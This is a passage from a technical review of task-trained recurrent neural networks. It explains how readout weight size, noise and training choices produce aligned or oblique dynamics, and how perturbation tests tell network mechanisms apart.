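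Kadmon, Timcheck and Ganguli (2020) had already studied this kind of feedback in *Predictive coding in balanced neural networks with noise, chaos and delays*, where they built it into networks so that the readout would track an external signal. The recurrent weights in their model subtract the current readout from the signal, and the difference drives the units. In simulations with 1,400 units, the readout's variance fell as 1/b when noise caused it and as 1/b² when chaos caused it, where b is the strength of the feedback. In their theory, the effective strength is b times the average slope of the units' nonlinearity, so saturated units weaken the feedback. Schuessler and colleagues found that gradient descent creates such feedback even when nobody specifies it.

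The linear model does not yet explain oblique dynamics. Its correlation ρ is small, about 0.06 with 256 units, only because activity from before training dominates the state, as in other lazy solutions. In a linear network, the size of the fluctuations does not depend on the average state, so larger activity does not reduce them. The model's solution combines strong noise suppression with a lazy correction of the average.

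### A nonlinear network that stores a value

Schuessler and colleagues used a memory task for the second model. After a brief positive or negative pulse, the network must hold its output at ẑ or −ẑ. It therefore needs two stable states that persist without input. They analyze only these states, not how the pulse moves the network between them.

The recurrent weights have the form

W = (1/N) U M Uᵀ

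The two columns of U contain independent standard normal numbers and define a plane in state space. M is a 2 × 2 matrix, and training changes only its four entries. The readout weights lie in the same plane and have a norm of 1. The coordinates of the state in the plane are κ = Uᵀx/N, and the output is

z = √N v_out·κ

where v_out is the readout direction in these coordinates. Activity outside the plane is noise that the leak damps, with a variance of σ² in each unit. At σ = 1 and N = 1,024, this noise has a total length of about 32, comparable to that of a typical stored state. But it spreads over more than a thousand dimensions, and the fluctuations within the plane remain of order 1/√N.

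Mean-field theory replaces sums over many units by averages over a probability distribution. In this model, a unit's activity is approximately normal with variance

σ_x² = ‖κ̄‖² + σ²

where κ̄ is the average state in the plane. The nonlinearity φ then acts on κ like multiplication by its average slope, ⟨φ′⟩. A stable state must satisfy

κ̄ = ⟨φ′⟩Mκ̄

so M needs an eigenvalue λ₊ = 1/⟨φ′⟩, with κ̄ as its eigenvector. The condition is the same as for the marginal solution, except that noise now contributes to the variance. Noise moves units onto the flatter parts of φ, which lowers the average slope, so the positive feedback λ₊ has to be stronger to sustain any activity at all.

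The calculation becomes explicit for φ(x) = erf(√π x/2), a function similar to tanh that also has a slope of 1 at zero and limits of ±1. Its average slope is 1/√(1 + πσ_x²/2). The smallest eigenvalue that can sustain activity is therefore

λ_min = √(1 + πσ²/2)

and above it the size of the stable state follows from

‖κ̄‖² = (2/π)(λ₊² − λ_min²)

Without noise, λ_min is 1. With σ = 1, it rises to √2.571, or about 1.60. If λ₊ = 2, then ‖κ̄‖² = 1.429/1.571 = 0.91, and the state has a norm of about 0.95. To produce an average output of 1 in a network of 1,024 units, the correlation must be

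ρ = ẑ/(√N‖κ̄‖) = 1/(32 × 0.95) ≈ 0.033

These equations describe an oblique solution but do not yet rule out one aligned with the readout. An eigenvalue just above 1.60 would give a very small state, which could produce the same average output if it pointed along the readout.

### Why small, correlated states fail

The fluctuations decide between these possibilities. A small displacement of the state along κ̄ decays at the rate

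1 − λ_min²/λ₊²

which approaches zero as λ₊ approaches λ_min. Near this transition, the network barely corrects such displacements, and noise accumulates. Within the plane, a displacement at right angles to κ̄ decays at the rate 1 − λ₋/λ₊, where λ₋ is the other eigenvalue of M. Negative feedback makes this second rate larger.

If M is symmetric, its two eigenvectors are perpendicular, and the output variance splits into a contribution from each:

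L_var = ρ²[σ²/(1 − λ_min²/λ₊²) + (πσ⁴/4)/(3λ₊² − λ_min²)] + (1 − ρ²)σ²/(1 − λ₋/λ₊)

The bracket contains the fluctuations along the stable state. Its second term is usually small and comes from chance variation in the overall noise level, which slightly changes the average slope of φ. The last term of the equation contains the fluctuations perpendicular to the stable state.

For N = 1,024, σ = 1, ẑ = 1 and λ₋ = −5, the formula gives the following rounded values.

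| λ₊ | Norm of κ̄ | ρ | Variance from fluctuations along κ̄ | Variance from fluctuations at right angles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.61 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 8.77 | 0.226 | 9.00 |
| 1.80 | 0.65 | 0.048 | 0.011 | 0.264 | 0.275 |
| 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.285 | 0.289 |
| 3.00 | 2.02 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Just above the transition, the state is small and has a substantial correlation with the readout, so its large fluctuations reach the output. The value of 9 indicates a problem but is not an accurate estimate, because the linear approximation used to calculate it fails here. The predicted fluctuation of κ along κ̄ is 0.34, three times the state's distance from zero, so the network would keep switching between its two stored values.

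Raising λ₊ helps because the state returns faster after a displacement and becomes larger. Since the average output must stay at 1, a larger state has to be less correlated with the readout, which therefore picks up less of the fluctuation along κ̄. Noise during training thus makes activity grow and rotate away from the readout.

Almost all the remaining output noise then comes from the direction perpendicular to the stable state, where the negative feedback acts. At λ₊ = 2, the decay rate in that direction is 1 + 5/2 = 3.5, and the output variance is about 0.29, compared with about 1.00 without negative feedback. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.54 and 1.00, and the two target values are 2 apart.

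Saturation keeps the activity from growing indefinitely. The effective negative feedback is λ₋ times the average slope of φ, which equals λ₋/λ₊. Larger activity lowers the slope and weakens the feedback, so the last term of the formula rises with λ₊. With λ₋ = −5, the total variance is smallest near λ₊ = 1.80, although it changes little between 1.80 and 2.00.

Schuessler and colleagues checked this account in simulations with 256 units, σ = 1 and λ₋ = −5. Just above the transition, noise made the network jump between its two stable states, and over time the output stopped depending on the starting state. At the predicted optimum, the network stayed near its starting state, and the outputs formed two overlapping distributions with nearly the right averages. With still larger λ₊, jumps became even less likely, but the output noise increased slightly. The average output also began to deviate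 from its target, which the theory does not predict.

### Testing the theory with gradient descent

An optimum of the loss is informative only if training reaches it, so Schuessler and colleagues trained the four entries of M by gradient descent, starting from zero, with σ = 1 and targets of ±1. The readout and input weights lay along the two columns of U.

At first the network had no stable state other than zero, and the bias dominated the loss. The positive feedback along the input direction grew faster and faster until it crossed λ_min, when the two stable states appeared and the bias dropped sharply. The norm of the state then rose quickly and the correlation fell. The negative feedback along the readout strengthened throughout, following nearly the same course as in the linear network. M was asymmetric during the first phase but later became approximately symmetric, as the formula for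 L_var requires.

The trained network with 1,024 units had a state of norm about 0.7 and a correlation of about 0.05, close to the table's optimum for λ₋ = −5 (norm 0.65, correlation 0.048). Schuessler and colleagues instead took λ₋ from each trained network and calculated the λ₊ that would minimize L_var. The predicted norms and correlations closely matched those of the trained networks at every size tested. The theory thus predicts how the state adapts to a given amount of negative feedback, but not how much feedback a given amount of training will produce.

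The results depart slightly from the simple scaling for oblique dynamics, in which the norm of κ̄ stays constant and ρ falls as 1/√N. The norm fell weakly with N, no faster than N^(−1/4), and ρ fell a little more slowly than 1/√N. According to the mean-field formula, this happens because fluctuations along κ̄ contribute less to the output in larger networks, so the optimum moves closer to the transition, where saturation is weaker. If λ₋ is held constant, balancing the two effects for large N gives a norm proportional to N^(−1/6) and a correlation proportional to N^(−1/3). Schuessler and colleagues did observe the simple scaling in more complex tasks.

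The course of training can also keep a network from reaching the optimum. In a second test with weaker noise, σ = 0.2, the negative feedback appeared only late in training, and M never became symmetric. When λ₋ passed through zero, the state's norm did not depend on network size, as the theory predicted. The theory also predicted that the norm would then shrink in large networks as the negative feedback grew, but the trained networks kept the larger states they had already formed. Schuessler and colleagues suggest that the loss is so flat above the optimum that gradient descent barely corrects an overshoot. This could also explain the simple scaling in the other tasks.

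The model explains why ρ is small, but not why the leading PCs can look unlike the output. Its average activity lies on a single line through the two stable states, so the first PC reconstructs the average output perfectly, even at ρ = 0.033. In richer tasks, activity outside the leading PCs can generate the output, so the leading PCs can follow a different pattern. Schuessler and colleagues propose that these patterns come from early, unstable solutions, which depend on the random initial weights and keep some of their features as training makes them robust. They left the details to future work.

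### When training can also change the readout

The mean-field theory keeps the readout weights fixed, and in this model the oblique solution is the best one only under that constraint. At λ₊ = 2, only a component of the readout with length 0.033 points along the stable state and contributes to the average output. The rest has a length of nearly 1 and transmits only noise. Removing it would leave the average output at 1 but reduce the variance from 0.289 to 0.003. The remaining readout would align perfectly with the stable state and be about as short as a small readout, which has a norm of 0.031 at this network size.

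In Vastola and Rajan's linear theory, published in October 2026, training changes all the weights. The theory uses the integration task of Bordelon and colleagues, with a target forgetting rate of c*. Its assumptions differ from those of the mean-field theory in several ways.

| | Mean-field theory of Schuessler and colleagues | Vastola and Rajan |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Saturating | Linear |
| Source of lasting activity | Recurrent feedback | Continuous random input |
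| Process noise | Equal in all directions | Can differ between directions |
| Weights that training changes | Recurrent | Input, recurrent and readout |
| Initial readout | Norm of 1 | Near zero |

Without noise, many networks solve the integration task equally well. For example, doubling the input weights u and halving the readout weights v leaves the output unchanged. With noise, these networks no longer perform equally well, because the noise in the output depends on v but not on u.

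It first affects the direction of the weights. If s_i is the noise strength along direction i, the input and readout weights along that direction initially grow at the rate

−s_i/(4γ) + √(s_i²/(16γ²) + 1/(c* + γ)²)

where γ is the leak rate and there is no penalty on large weights. The rate is lower in noisier directions. With γ = 1 and c* = 0.2, it is 0.72 for s = 0.5 and 0.47 for s = 2, so over 10 units of training time the quieter direction gains on the noisier one by a factor of about 12. The input, recurrent and readout weights consequently all align with the least noisy direction, and the result depends less on the initial weights than in the noise-free theory.

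This effect requires noise that differs between directions, unlike the noise in the 2024 study. The second effect does not need such differences. Once the weights have aligned, let u and v stand for the sizes of the input and readout weights, σ² for the noise strength along their shared direction, and c for the rate at which the network forgets. Without noise, u² − v² stays constant during training, so weights that start at equal sizes remain equal. With noise,

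d(u² − v²)/dτ = σ²v²/c

The right-hand side is positive as long as the readout is not zero. Training keeps the product uv near 1, as the task requires, while u grows without limit and v shrinks towards zero. This process is also slow. The equation implies that, late in training, v falls as τ^(−1/4) and the output variance falls as τ^(−1/2).

A penalty on large input and readout weights stops this growth, but then too much noise can prevent learning. Vastola and Rajan derived a critical noise strength that is approximately 1/(2c*β) for a weak penalty of strength β. Above this threshold, a network with no output has the lowest loss. For c* = 1 and β = 0.2, their exact formula gives a threshold of σ² ≈ 2.15.

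They also considered a network whose input and readout weights stay fixed at u = v = 1, which is closer to the situation in the mean-field theory. This network can reduce noise only by forgetting faster. At σ² = 1, the best forgetting rate is 2.4 times the target rate, and for σ² of 3 or more it is infinite. Faster forgetting is negative feedback along the readout, as in the 2024 study, but here the memory uses the same direction, so suppressing the noise destroys the memory. In an oblique network, the positive feedback that sustains the memory and the negative feedback that suppresses output noise act along nearly perpendicular directions, so training can strengthen both.

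The two theories therefore agree that noise favors a network whose output is insensitive to fluctuations, but they differ in which weights can change to achieve this. If the readout is large and fixed, only the recurrent weights can change, and they suppress noise along the readout and move the main activity away from it. A trainable readout can also become shorter. In a network that sustains its own activity, the recurrent weights and saturation determine the size of the stored state, so larger input weights cannot compensate for a very short readout. The readout would therefore be more likely to shrink towards the small scale, 1/√N, than to zero, and the dynamics would become aligned.

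Whether this happens in practice depends on the length of training and the strength of the noise. In the mean-field example with σ = 1, plain gradient descent would shrink the useless part of the readout by a factor of e in about 1.75/η steps. In the linear model, negative feedback takes 2.33/η steps to halve the output variance, so the two processes could compete. But when Schuessler and colleagues trained all the weights on five tasks, the readout norms changed only weakly, and the gap between small and large readouts remained. Those runs used Adam for at most 6,000 steps and noise with σ² of 0.02 or less, which pushes the readout to shrink much less strongly than σ = 1 does. The initial readout norm can therefore control alignment for a realistic length of training, but much longer training or stronger noise could still turn an oblique network into an aligned one.

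## Training experiments with small and large readout weights

The theory so far covers networks that hold a constant output or produce a single oscillation. Schuessler and colleagues trained networks on five harder tasks from neuroscience to test whether the readout norm also determines alignment there.

| Task | What the network must do | Outputs | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Generate a clockwise or anticlockwise rotation, depending on which of two inputs delivered a brief pulse | 2 | 1,000 |
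| 3-bit flip-flop | Hold the sign of the latest pulse on each of three inputs | 3 | 4,000 |
| Context-dependent decision | Output the sign of one of two noisy signals, which a context input selects | 1 | 4,000 |
| Pulse comparison | Output which of two pulses was larger, with a random delay between them | 1 | 6,000 |
| Complex sine | Generate a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input | 1 | 6,000 |

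The experiments used five networks with small initial readout weights and five with large ones for each task, 50 in total. Every network had 512 units, and all its weights were trained with Adam. Training included process noise, and each trial began from a random state in which the units' activities had a standard deviation of 1.

The learning rates were the same for both readout sizes in the cycling and complex-sine tasks. Networks with large readouts had twice the learning rate of those with small readouts in the flip-flop and pulse-comparison tasks, and ten times the rate in the context-dependent decision task. The difference in alignment appeared in all five tasks, including the two with equal rates, so the learning rate cannot be its main cause.

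### Alignment across the five tasks

In every task, small initial readout weights led to a large correlation ρ, and large initial weights led to a small one. The size of the activity was similar across networks and tasks, so the correlation had to make up for the difference in readout norm. The small readouts grew during training but remained much smaller than the large ones.

A calculation suggests why the small readouts had to grow. Suppose the units in a network trained on the cycling task have a typical activity of 1, so that the state has a length of about 22.6, and the readout keeps its initial size. The correlation ρ must then be about 0.03 with a large readout and 0.71 with a small one, which is the highest possible value for two outputs. The flip-flop task has three outputs of ±1 and a maximum ρ of 0.58, so with a small readout the units would need a typical activity of at least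 1.7. A network can avoid such high correlation or activity by enlarging its readout a little.

Large readout weights increased both D_x,90, the number of PCs needed to capture the activity, and D_fit,90, the number needed to fit the output, but they increased D_fit,90 much more. The activity of the oblique networks was therefore only somewhat higher-dimensional, while their output depended on PCs ranked much lower by variance.

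Three of the tasks have outputs that take only the values 1 and −1, and a reviewer asked what alignment means there. Schuessler and colleagues answered with the extreme case of a network with only two states. Its one PC is the line between them, and alignment describes the angle between this line and the readout weights.

### The cycling networks

Schuessler and colleagues examined the cycling task more closely in two networks of 256 units. Training ran for 5,000 steps and changed only the recurrent weights, so the readout norms stayed at their initial values.

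| | Small readout | Large readout |
|---|---|---|
| PCs for 90% of the variance | 4 | 5 |
| R² of the output from two PCs | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| PCs for an output R² of 0.9 | 2 | 8 |
| Rotation in the first two PCs | Opposite directions in the two contexts | Same direction in both contexts |

The two networks have almost the same dimension by the usual measure, but the principal components that explain 90% of the variance are enough to reconstruct the output only in the aligned network.

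Even the aligned network needs more dimensions than its output has. The input pulse ends after one time unit, and from then on, apart from noise, the network's current state alone determines how that state changes. Clockwise and anticlockwise rotations pass through the same points of the output plane in opposite directions, so the network must separate the two paths along at least one more dimension, which holds a memory of the pulse.

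The aligned and oblique networks differ most visibly in how activity rotates in the leading PCs. The task requires opposite rotations in the two contexts, and activity in the first two PCs of the aligned network also reverses direction. In the oblique network, this activity rotates the same way in both contexts, although the output still reverses. Schuessler and colleagues call this co-rotation. Russo and colleagues had seen the same mismatch between motor cortex and muscles in the monkey experiment on which the task is based.

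A four-unit example shows how a network can combine co-rotation with a reversing output. Let a be 1 in one context and −1 in the other, and let the state be

x(t) = (10 cos ωt, aB sin ωt, C sin ωt, a)

The two outputs are cos ωt and a sin ωt, which the network can read from the first and second units. The fourth unit keeps the two paths apart. When plotted against each other, the first and second units rotate in opposite directions in the two contexts, while the first and third rotate in the same direction. If B = 8 and C = 2, the first two PCs are the first and second units, and they rotate as the output does. If B = 2 and C = 8, the second PC is the third unit instead, and the first two PCs rotate in the same direction in both contexts. The two versions differ only in the sizes of the four signals, not in their time courses.

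Schuessler and colleagues found both co-rotation and counter-rotation in each of their two trained networks. The aligned network co-rotated in the plot of its first PC against its third, and the oblique network counter-rotated in the plot of its first PC against its fourth. The direction of rotation depends on which pair of PCs is plotted, so anyone claiming co-rotation needs to specify the pair and its share of the variance.

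Two PCs recovered almost none of the oblique network's output (R² = 0.005), which co-rotation alone does not explain. In the four-unit example with C = 8, the leading PCs still reconstruct the first output perfectly and the second not at all, for an average R² of 0.5. Two equal circles traversed in the same direction at the output's frequency always give this value, whatever their relative timing. The much lower R² requires another factor, such as leading activity at a different frequency from the output. Power spectra support this explanation. In some of the cycling networks with large readouts, the first PCs had considerable power at frequencies other than the target.

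### Leading and trailing activity

To explain how the dominant activity can differ so much from the output, Schuessler and colleagues split the state into its part along the leading PCs, x_lead, and the trailing activity, x_trail. The output is then

z = ‖w_out‖(ρ_lead‖x_lead‖ + ρ_trail‖x_trail‖)

where ρ_lead and ρ_trail are the correlations of the two parts with the readout weights.

If the state of a 512-unit network has a leading part of length 22.6 and a trailing part of length 2, the trailing part contributes only 0.8% of the state's squared length. With small readout weights, of norm 0.044, the trailing part can change the output by at most 0.09, which happens when it points exactly along those weights. An output of 1 must therefore come mainly from the leading part.

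With a large readout (norm 1), the same trailing activity produces an output of 1 when its correlation with the readout weights is 0.5. The leading part can also produce this output, at a correlation of 0.044. These two solutions give two kinds of oblique network.

In a coupled oblique network, the leading activity produces the output through a small projection onto the readout weights. Such a network resembles an aligned one except in the angle and size of its readout. The mean-field model of a stored value is an example, since its first principal component reconstructs the average output perfectly.

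In a decoupled oblique network, the trailing activity produces the output, and the leading activity is almost uncorrelated with the readout weights. The cycling network with a large readout is an example. Its leading activity still has to be stable and compatible with the trailing activity, but the loss does not require it to resemble the target.

Coupled and decoupled networks both have a small ρ, but the output can be reconstructed from the leading PCs only in coupled networks.

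The split shows that decoupling is possible, but not that training will produce it. Schuessler and colleagues' explanation is that the leading patterns survive from early, unstable solutions. They present this only as a putative mechanism and give no derivation like the one for the size and angle of a stored state.

### Differences between training runs

If the task does not determine the leading activity, networks that start from different random weights should end up with different leading activity. Schuessler and colleagues compared three aligned and three oblique networks on the cycling task. The paths of the aligned networks in the first three principal components (PCs) were nearly identical after rotation. The paths of the oblique networks differed visibly in shape, and the leading PCs of these networks contained different frequencies.

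For a numerical comparison across tasks, they ran pairs of networks on the same trials and rotated one network's activity to match the other's as closely as possible. If X̂ and Ŷ are the two sets of states with each unit's average removed, the dissimilarity is

d(X, Y) = min_Q arccos[Tr(X̂ŶᵀQ)/(‖X̂‖‖Ŷ‖)]

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is an angle. It is zero if the two sets of states have the same shape, regardless of their orientation and overall size, and 90 degrees if the two networks' signals are entirely uncorrelated in time.

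This measure weights each component according to its variance. Suppose two oblique networks share only an output signal with 1% of the variance, and the rest of their activity is uncorrelated. Their dissimilarity is 89.4 degrees, almost the maximum, even though they produce identical outputs. If two networks instead share 99% of their variance, the dissimilarity is at most 8.1 degrees. Schuessler and colleagues preferred this measure to canonical correlation analysis, a common alternative that first rescales components to the same variance, which tends to amplify noise in small ones. Their measure is suitable for comparing dominant activity, but it is not a sensitive test of whether the small components that produce the output agree.

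Dissimilarity was higher among oblique networks than among aligned ones in all five tasks. The cycling task had the largest dissimilarity and the largest difference between the two groups. The flip-flop task had the smallest difference. On this task, the oblique networks were generally noisier than the aligned ones, but their paths showed no visible qualitative differences.

The different demands of the two tasks may explain this contrast. A flip-flop network must be able to hold any of eight combinations of signs until a new pulse arrives. Noise would destroy a memory held in small, weakly stable activity, so the eight states probably have to be far apart in the leading PCs. A cycling network needs a stable rhythm and a memory of one of two directions, which many large activity patterns can provide.

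Each comparison uses five networks, or ten pairs, per task and readout size. These samples are large enough to show a consistent ordering across five tasks, but too small to show how often training produces coupled and decoupled solutions.

### Why training does not simply rescale the readout

A reviewer asked why training in the five-task study left the readout weights at roughly their initial scale instead of optimizing them. Schuessler and colleagues replied that small changes to the internal weights are enough to solve the tasks. How much the readout weights change depends on the training algorithm and on how the researcher builds the scale of the weights into the network.

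According to the paper, plain gradient descent is unsuitable when the readout weights are small, because it changes only those weights, and training often diverges or fails. Adam avoids this by normalizing the gradients, which shifts learning towards the recurrent weights.

An estimate of the first training step shows how large this effect is. The output changes by about x_i per unit change in readout weight i, and by about w_out,i φ(x_j) per unit change in recurrent weight W_ij. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so the total output change is proportional to the sum of the squared effects. Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate η, so the total change is about η times the sum of the absolute effects. For units with activity of order 1, the output changes per step are as follows.

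| | Gradient descent: readout weights | Gradient descent: recurrent weights | Adam: readout weights | Adam: recurrent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small readout | ηN | η | ηN | ηN |
| Large readout | ηN | ηN | ηN | ηN^(3/2) |

With a small readout and 512 units, plain gradient descent changes the output about 500 times faster through the readout weights than through the recurrent weights. The readout can therefore fit the output as well as the existing activity allows before the recurrent weights change much. This problem did not arise in the 2020 study of learning in linear and nonlinear networks because only the recurrent weights were trained. With Adam, the recurrent weights dominate when the readout is large, but the two groups contribute equally when it is small, which is consistent with the observation that the small readouts grew noticeably.

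The estimate does not explain why the gap between small and large readouts persisted through thousands of steps. In the cycling task, training used 1,000 Adam steps with a learning rate of 0.02/512. If a readout weight had moved in the same direction at every step, it would have changed by about 0.04, nearly the size of a typical large weight and about 20 times that of a small one. Training was therefore long enough for a small readout to become large, but this did not happen. Schuessler and colleagues leave a full explanation to future work.

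The reviewer also mentioned FORCE learning, a method by Sussillo and Abbott that trains the readout weights while the output feeds back into the network, so changing the readout also changes a feedback loop inside the network. Schuessler and colleagues expect only aligned solutions from this method, because the feedback links the output directly to the internal dynamics, and the readout weights stay small. In their own networks, which have no such feedback, training only the readout would merely select from existing activity, much as lazy learning does, and noise during training eliminates such solutions.

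### What default settings produce

Many researchers never choose a readout norm, because their software chooses it for them. PyTorch, the library that Schuessler and colleagues used, initializes linear layers with a scheme called Kaiming uniform, as *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026) notes. For a readout from N units, PyTorch's version draws each weight uniformly from the range between −1/√N and 1/√N. A uniform distribution of this width has a variance of 1/(3N), so the readout norm is about

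√(N · 1/(3N)) = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58

for any N. At 512 units this is 13 times the norm of a small readout. The default therefore belongs to the large scale, and the difference from a small readout widens as networks grow.

How strongly such a readout affects the dynamics also depends on the initial recurrent weights. The five-task study used g = 1.5. When Schuessler and colleagues instead started from small recurrent weights, so that activity decayed in the untrained network, some of the differences between aligned and oblique networks became less pronounced. This supports their account of decoupling, since a network whose activity decays has few random patterns that could carry over into the trained solution.

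Default settings can combine a large readout with small recurrent weights. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, a study of how much networks trained on the same task differ, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) drew the weights of the 128-unit networks in their main experiments from PyTorch's default range. This gives the readout a norm of 0.58 and the recurrent weights a g of 0.58, well below the value of 1 at which activity becomes self-sustaining. The strong contrast in the five-task study should therefore not be expected in every network with a default readout.

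### Other activation functions

The five-task study used tanh, which can take both positive and negative values. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, compared tanh with two functions that are never negative. ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, while a sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For each function, they trained networks with and without requiring each unit to be either excitatory or inhibitory. They trained 100 networks of 100 units for each of the resulting six network types on each task. The three tasks were making a context-dependent decision, making a go/no-go decision about whether an input exceeds a threshold, and storing a number.

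Tolmachev and Engel measured ρ in the 50 best networks of each type, using the periods when the task required an output. The networks fell between fully aligned and strongly oblique. Alignment depended on the task and the activation function. ReLU networks on the go/no-go task were the most aligned, and tanh networks tended to be more oblique than networks with the other two activation functions. All types had the same noise levels and the same procedure for initializing the readout.

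The interpretation depends on the size of that readout. Tolmachev and Engel describe it as small because its weights have a standard deviation of 1/N, but their stated procedure also gives the weights a mean of 1/√N. For 100 units, the weights are close to 0.1 and the readout norm is about 1, which is the large scale. On this reading, the networks had large readouts, and the surprising result is that they were not more oblique, rather than that some were partly oblique.

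Two features of the training could have increased the networks' alignment. The loss penalized the squared activity of the units, and smaller activity requires a larger ρ unless the readout grows. Tolmachev and Engel also kept all readout weights non-negative. In ReLU and sigmoid networks, the activity is also non-negative, so the units' contributions to the output cannot cancel. If half the units have an activity of 1 and the others are silent, the state has a correlation of 0.71 with a readout of equal positive weights. This effect would make ReLU and sigmoid networks appear more aligned than tanh networks even if they solved the task in the same way, although subtracting each unit's average over time reduces it.

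In the context-dependent decision task, the ReLU and sigmoid networks largely suppressed the irrelevant signal, while the stable states of the tanh networks spread out almost evenly according to its value. Activity that follows an irrelevant signal adds variance without contributing to the output, which would by itself lower ρ.

Circuit models fitted to the activity suggested that tanh networks block the irrelevant signal by saturating the units that receive it, whereas ReLU and sigmoid networks inhibit those units. When Tolmachev and Engel presented irrelevant signals stronger than any in training, the signals began to influence the choices of the ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of the tanh networks, as the circuit models predicted. The activation function can therefore change what a network computes as well as the angle between its activity and its readout.

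### Controlling the variation between solutions

Networks can also differ when only the random starting point changes. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reported qualitatively different solutions among networks with identical settings. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes the same problem in networks that switch between rhythms and recommends checking a proposed mechanism across several independent runs.

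Huang and colleagues measured such variation in 3,400 networks trained on flip-flop memory, delayed comparison, sine-wave generation and path integration, in which a network tracks a position from its velocity. They usually trained 50 networks per condition and compared them at three levels. For behavior, they measured how much the networks' errors varied on trials longer than those in training. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts each network's next state from its recent activity, and compared the rules after rotating them to match as closely as possible. For connectivity, they compared the recurrent weights after finding the best match between the networks' units.

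One of their experiments varied a quantity closely related to the readout norm. They computed the output as

f(t) = (1/(γN)) W_readout φ(h(t))

where h(t) is the state and γ controls how much the internal activity changes during training. With readout weights of order 1, the effective readout norm is 1/(γ√N). Setting γ to 1 thus gives a small readout, and lowering γ to 1/√N gives a large one.

Networks with larger γ, and so smaller effective readouts, developed more similar dynamics, consistent with the lower dissimilarity of aligned networks in the 2024 study. Their recurrent weights became less similar, however, because training moved them further from their starting points. Errors on longer trials also varied more, so networks with similar activity on the training task can still behave differently outside it. Huang and colleagues attribute this variation partly to overfitting.

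The two studies agree, but neither directly replicates the other. Huang and colleagues attribute the variation at small γ to lazy learning, whereas Schuessler and colleagues' oblique networks had changed substantially under noise. Huang and colleagues also mainly compared how states follow one another in time, while Schuessler and colleagues compared the shapes of paths. When Huang and colleagues used a shape-based measure, the factors they tested did not have the same effects.

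Other changes to the training had clearer effects on dynamics, weights and behavior. With γ held at 1, larger networks were more alike in all three. Under standard scaling, though, larger networks tend to learn more lazily, which can make their dynamics vary more. Penalties that favored low-rank or sparse recurrent weights also reduced variation in all three.

More demanding tasks also made the dynamics more similar. In the delayed comparison, for example, Huang and colleagues added a second output for the size of the difference between the two stimuli. The networks' dynamics then varied less, though their weights varied more. This fits the account of decoupling, because each additional output constrains another aspect of the activity and leaves less of it free to vary.

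Researchers can also deliberately search for solutions that ordinary training tends to miss. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) introduced a method that trains networks one after another and penalizes each new network if the activity of earlier ones linearly predicts its own. The usual solutions to the tested tasks store information in stable or slowly changing states, but the alternative networks stored it in continuously changing patterns. Some of them also performed better under difficult conditions not included in their training.

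In *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of how solutions vary within such a range. A single parameter controls how far learning reshapes the recurrent weights. At one end, the network is a reservoir, in which the recurrent weights stay random and the readout extracts the output from the activity they generate. At the other, learning restructures the recurrent weights to produce activity suited to the task. Intermediate values give a continuous family of networks that all perform the same task.

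In nonlinear networks, Clark and colleagues found that activity changed abruptly along this range, from chaotic and high-dimensional to ordered and low-dimensional. The ordered networks continued to produce the right output after the trained period, like the aligned sine-wave network but unlike the lazy one. In the theory, individual units' responses follow a Gaussian distribution when the recurrent weights are random and a task-dependent, non-Gaussian distribution when learning has restructured the weights.

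Clark and colleagues then trained networks to reproduce the muscle activity of macaques during reaching and compared the networks with simultaneous recordings from motor cortex. The best match had relatively little restructuring and combined learned structure with considerable randomness. All the networks in the family produce the required muscle activity, so the recordings were needed to determine which amount of restructuring fit best.

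## Perturbation and noise tests on trained networks

The correlation ρ measures only how the readout depends on the current state. To find out how activity affects later output, researchers perturb the state in a chosen direction and track the output.

### Influence now and influence later

Suppose a push shifts the state by Δx at time t_p. If the push is small, it changes the output at a later time t by about

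δz(t) = w_out·Φ(t, t_p)Δx

where the matrix Φ(t, t_p) describes how the network carries a small displacement forward from t_p to t. At the moment of the push, Φ is the identity matrix, and only the part of the push along the readout weights changes the output. Later, a push at right angles to w_out may reach the output, while a push along w_out may die out. The right-hand side equals q·Δx with q = Φᵀw_out, and Qian and Pehlevan use the squared length of q, integrated over time, to measure how sensitive a readout is to process noise.

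The three-unit oblique example specified the paths of the units but not the connections behind them. With a fourth unit, two different sets of connections can produce the same paths. Let the state be

x(t) = (10 sin ωt/2, 8 cos ωt/2, sin ωt, cos ωt)

and let the output be the activity of unit 3. In both versions, units 1 and 2 sustain the large, slow rotation by themselves. In the driven version, units 3 and 4 follow them: after any disturbance they return to x₁x₂/40 and (x₂/8)² − (x₁/10)², which equal sin ωt and cos ωt. In the independent version, units 3 and 4 sustain their own rotation and have no connection to units 1 and 2. Suppose that a self-sustaining pair returns to its usual ellipse or circle after a push but keeps its new phase. Pushes of size 10 at t = 0 then have the following effects.

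| | Driven version | Independent version |
|---|---|---|
| Push along unit 1 | No immediate change, but the output ends up a quarter of a cycle ahead | No change at any time |
| Push along unit 3 | The output jumps by 10, then returns to its old course | The output jumps by 10 and ends up almost a quarter of a cycle ahead |

Without noise or pushes, the two versions have identical activity, so they have the same PCs, the same ρ (about 0.08) and the same share of variance in the first two PCs (98.8%). Only the pushes show that the leading activity sets the timing of the output in the driven version and has no effect on it in the independent one.

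### Single pushes in the cycling task

To test their trained networks, Schuessler and colleagues let a network run undisturbed until time t_p, shifted its state once, and compared its later activity with that of an unperturbed copy. The shift imitates a very short optogenetic stimulus, in which light activates or silences selected neurons.

They expected the effect of a perturbation to depend on the positive feedback loops that sustain a network's activity. These loops run mainly along the leading principal components (PCs), so a perturbation along a leading PC can have lasting effects. In an aligned network, the readout weights lie largely in the same directions, so a perturbation along them should also disrupt the dynamics. In an oblique network, a perturbation along the readout weights largely misses the loops and should disrupt the dynamics less.

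Their example used the two 256-unit cycling networks. At t = 9, near the end of the first output cycle, they applied a push of size 34 along either the first readout vector or the first principal component.

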